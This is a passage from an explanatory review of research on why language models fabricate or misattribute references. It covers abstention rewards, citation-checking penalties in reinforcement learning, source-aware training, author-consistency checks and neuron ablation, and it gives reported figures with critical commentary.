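In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds r. This is the same rule as Kalai and colleagues' penalty with t = r. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without badly reducing performance, especially in larger models. These results cover wrong answers in general and don't show how the method affects references.

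*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) applies a penalty directly to references. Its models search a collection of papers while they write peer reviews and replies to them. Software then checks every entry in the reference list against the records the search returned. An entry passes only if its title and arXiv number match the same record. If any entry fails, the whole attempt loses 1 point.

This rule should catch both kinds of invented work, as well as a real title with another paper's number. But it doesn't compare authors, so a misattributed work could pass. It also penalises correct references that the model generated from memory instead of retrieving. Because one false reference is penalised as heavily as ten, the safest strategy may be to cite very little.

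*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find the paper that belongs in a gap in a published text. The model gets five actions to search and read, and must then choose a paper it has retrieved. It makes eight attempts at each training passage, and the reward depends only on whether it picks the paper the original author cited.

The model chooses an indexed record, so it can't submit an invented work unless the index already contains one. It can still choose a real paper that doesn't support the sentence, so the reward mainly teaches it to choose the right source. The reward can also be too strict, because a paper other than the expected one might support the sentence equally well.

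### Teaching a model where it read something

Another approach trains a model to store facts together with their sources in its weights, so that it can cite without searching. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), using 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document had a code made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston.

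1. They continued the training of a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents and their codes.
2. They used questions about half the documents to teach the model to give an answer followed by the code of its source.
3. They tested it on questions about the other half.

When the code appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model mostly failed to connect it with individual facts. When the code followed every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. Repeating the codes made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In an alternative that needed the code only once, the model recited the rest of the document before giving the code.

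Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from fictional biographies to Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, and used each document's title as its code. They tested adding the title to the text against "active indexing", which also trains the model on generated questions and answers. Some questions are about the contents of a named document, while others require an answer with its sources. The table shows the percentage of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's citations that were correct.

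| Source of the questions | Title added to the text | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| New fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Active indexing clearly helped, but about two-thirds or more of the citations were still wrong by this measure. In the last two rows, a citation counted as correct only if it matched the document the question was based on, so some citations marked wrong may have supported the answer. The method also added generated text about seven times the size of the original collection.

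Active indexing worked much better than repeating the original text when the model had only a question and its own answer from which to name the source. In that test, extra passes over the text lowered accuracy from 7.8% to 6.0%, while active indexing brought it to 54.2%. Extra passes did help when the model was shown a document's full text, raising accuracy from 27.0% to 74.6%. This may help explain why models recall widely cited papers best, since those papers appear in many different contexts and not just in many copies.

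Neither study shows whether such training prevents fabricated references. Both teams restricted the model's output to codes or titles that existed in the collection, which rules out invented titles whatever the model has learned. The citations also had no author field, so misattribution couldn't occur. The tests measure whether the model picks the right document from the collection. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which got 23.0% of its citations right on the Wikipedia questions and none on the web pages or scientific papers. However, GPT-4.1 could write any title and hadn't been trained on that set of titles.

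### Asking the model who wrote it

An early way to detect invented references was to question the model that produced them. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues asked GPT-4, ChatGPT and other models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They then asked each model, in three separate sessions, who wrote each paper it had named. If the answers disagreed, the title was probably invented. They got the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts.

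Web searches found no exact match for 46.8% of GPT-4's 1,000 titles. Questions about a title's authors separated real titles from invented ones with an AUC of 0.878. Asking GPT-4 directly whether the title existed did about as well (0.887), but the author questions worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods gave the best results, though all these models are long obsolete.

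The method should be best at catching wholly invented sources, because no particular author goes with the title, so the answers are likely to vary. It is less reliable when an invented title is credited to real authors. GPT-4 made up the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times it was asked. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the consistent answers made the invented title look real.

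Detecting misattributed works requires a different comparison. Agrawal and colleagues' models supplied only titles, so there was no original author list to check, and the method compares the answers only with one another. Comparing them with the authors listed in the reference could expose a one-off mistake, but not one that the model makes every time.

All nine models in Chen and colleagues' data got far more titles right than author lists. If a model's wrong author lists varied from one session to the next, the check would also reject a large share of the real papers.

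Naser's later checks for references that recur across runs or models rely on a similar idea. Naboulsi instead examined the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. A probe trained to separate true from false general statements did no better than chance on citations, with an AUC of 0.434. Another probe, trained on citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions it hadn't seen. This shows that the model's internal activity differs between real and fabricated citations, but not that the model could use the difference to decline. Neither Naboulsi nor Agrawal and colleagues report separate results for the three types.

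### Switching off neurons linked to errors

Chen and colleagues repeated their author-neuron experiment for the other four fields. Of the nearly 1.8 million neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they identified between 30 and 224 per field whose activity predicted errors. They then had the model write new references with those neurons partly or fully switched off. The table shows each field's accuracy when they changed only that field's neurons.

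| Field | Neurons changed | Normal | Half strength | Fully off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 76.5% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 24.2% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 44.3% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 41.1% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Turning a field's neurons fully off improved accuracy by more than six points for titles and authors but reduced it for years and venues. With independent samples of about 100 references per condition, the standard error of a difference in title or author accuracy is about 5.7 points, so both improvements are only slightly larger than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

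Chen and colleagues stress that switching off the chosen neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four of the five fields. But switching off random neurons cut title accuracy by 16 points. That is a surprisingly large drop for such a tiny share of the network, and it suggests that the results vary a lot between runs. Comparison with the normal model is also more relevant to anyone who wants better references. There is stronger evidence that the chosen neurons affect errors when their activity is increased. When the team multiplied it by four, accuracy fell in every field, to 4.7% for titles.

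More accurate titles don't guarantee fewer false references. With the title neurons turned off, 82.8% of titles but only 20.2% of author lists were correct. At least 62.6% of references therefore had a correct title with authors marked wrong, compared with at least 58.8% normally. Some of those author lists may only have been incomplete. If they were actually wrong, the intervention may have replaced some invented works with misattributed ones. Chen and colleagues scored individual fields and didn't sort the references into types.

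### Training for reasoning can make recall worse

Chen and colleagues also compared two smaller models trained to imitate the worked reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation, with ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models of the same sizes. When asked for 15 references at a time, the distilled model with 14 billion parameters got 0.4% completely right, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary one. At 32 billion parameters, the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%.

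The loss was uneven. In the larger pair, DOI accuracy was 18.8% for the distilled model and 53.5% for the ordinary one, but author accuracy was almost identical (13.3% and 13.1%). When asked for only five references, the distilled model did better on authors and years but still got fewer references completely right.

Chen and colleagues suggest that this training favours reasoning at the expense of memorised facts. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so the result may come from the distillation and not from reasoning. The result is also too narrow to show that today's reasoning models cite less accurately. But when a model cites from memory, longer reasoning can't supply a page number or DOI that it never learned.
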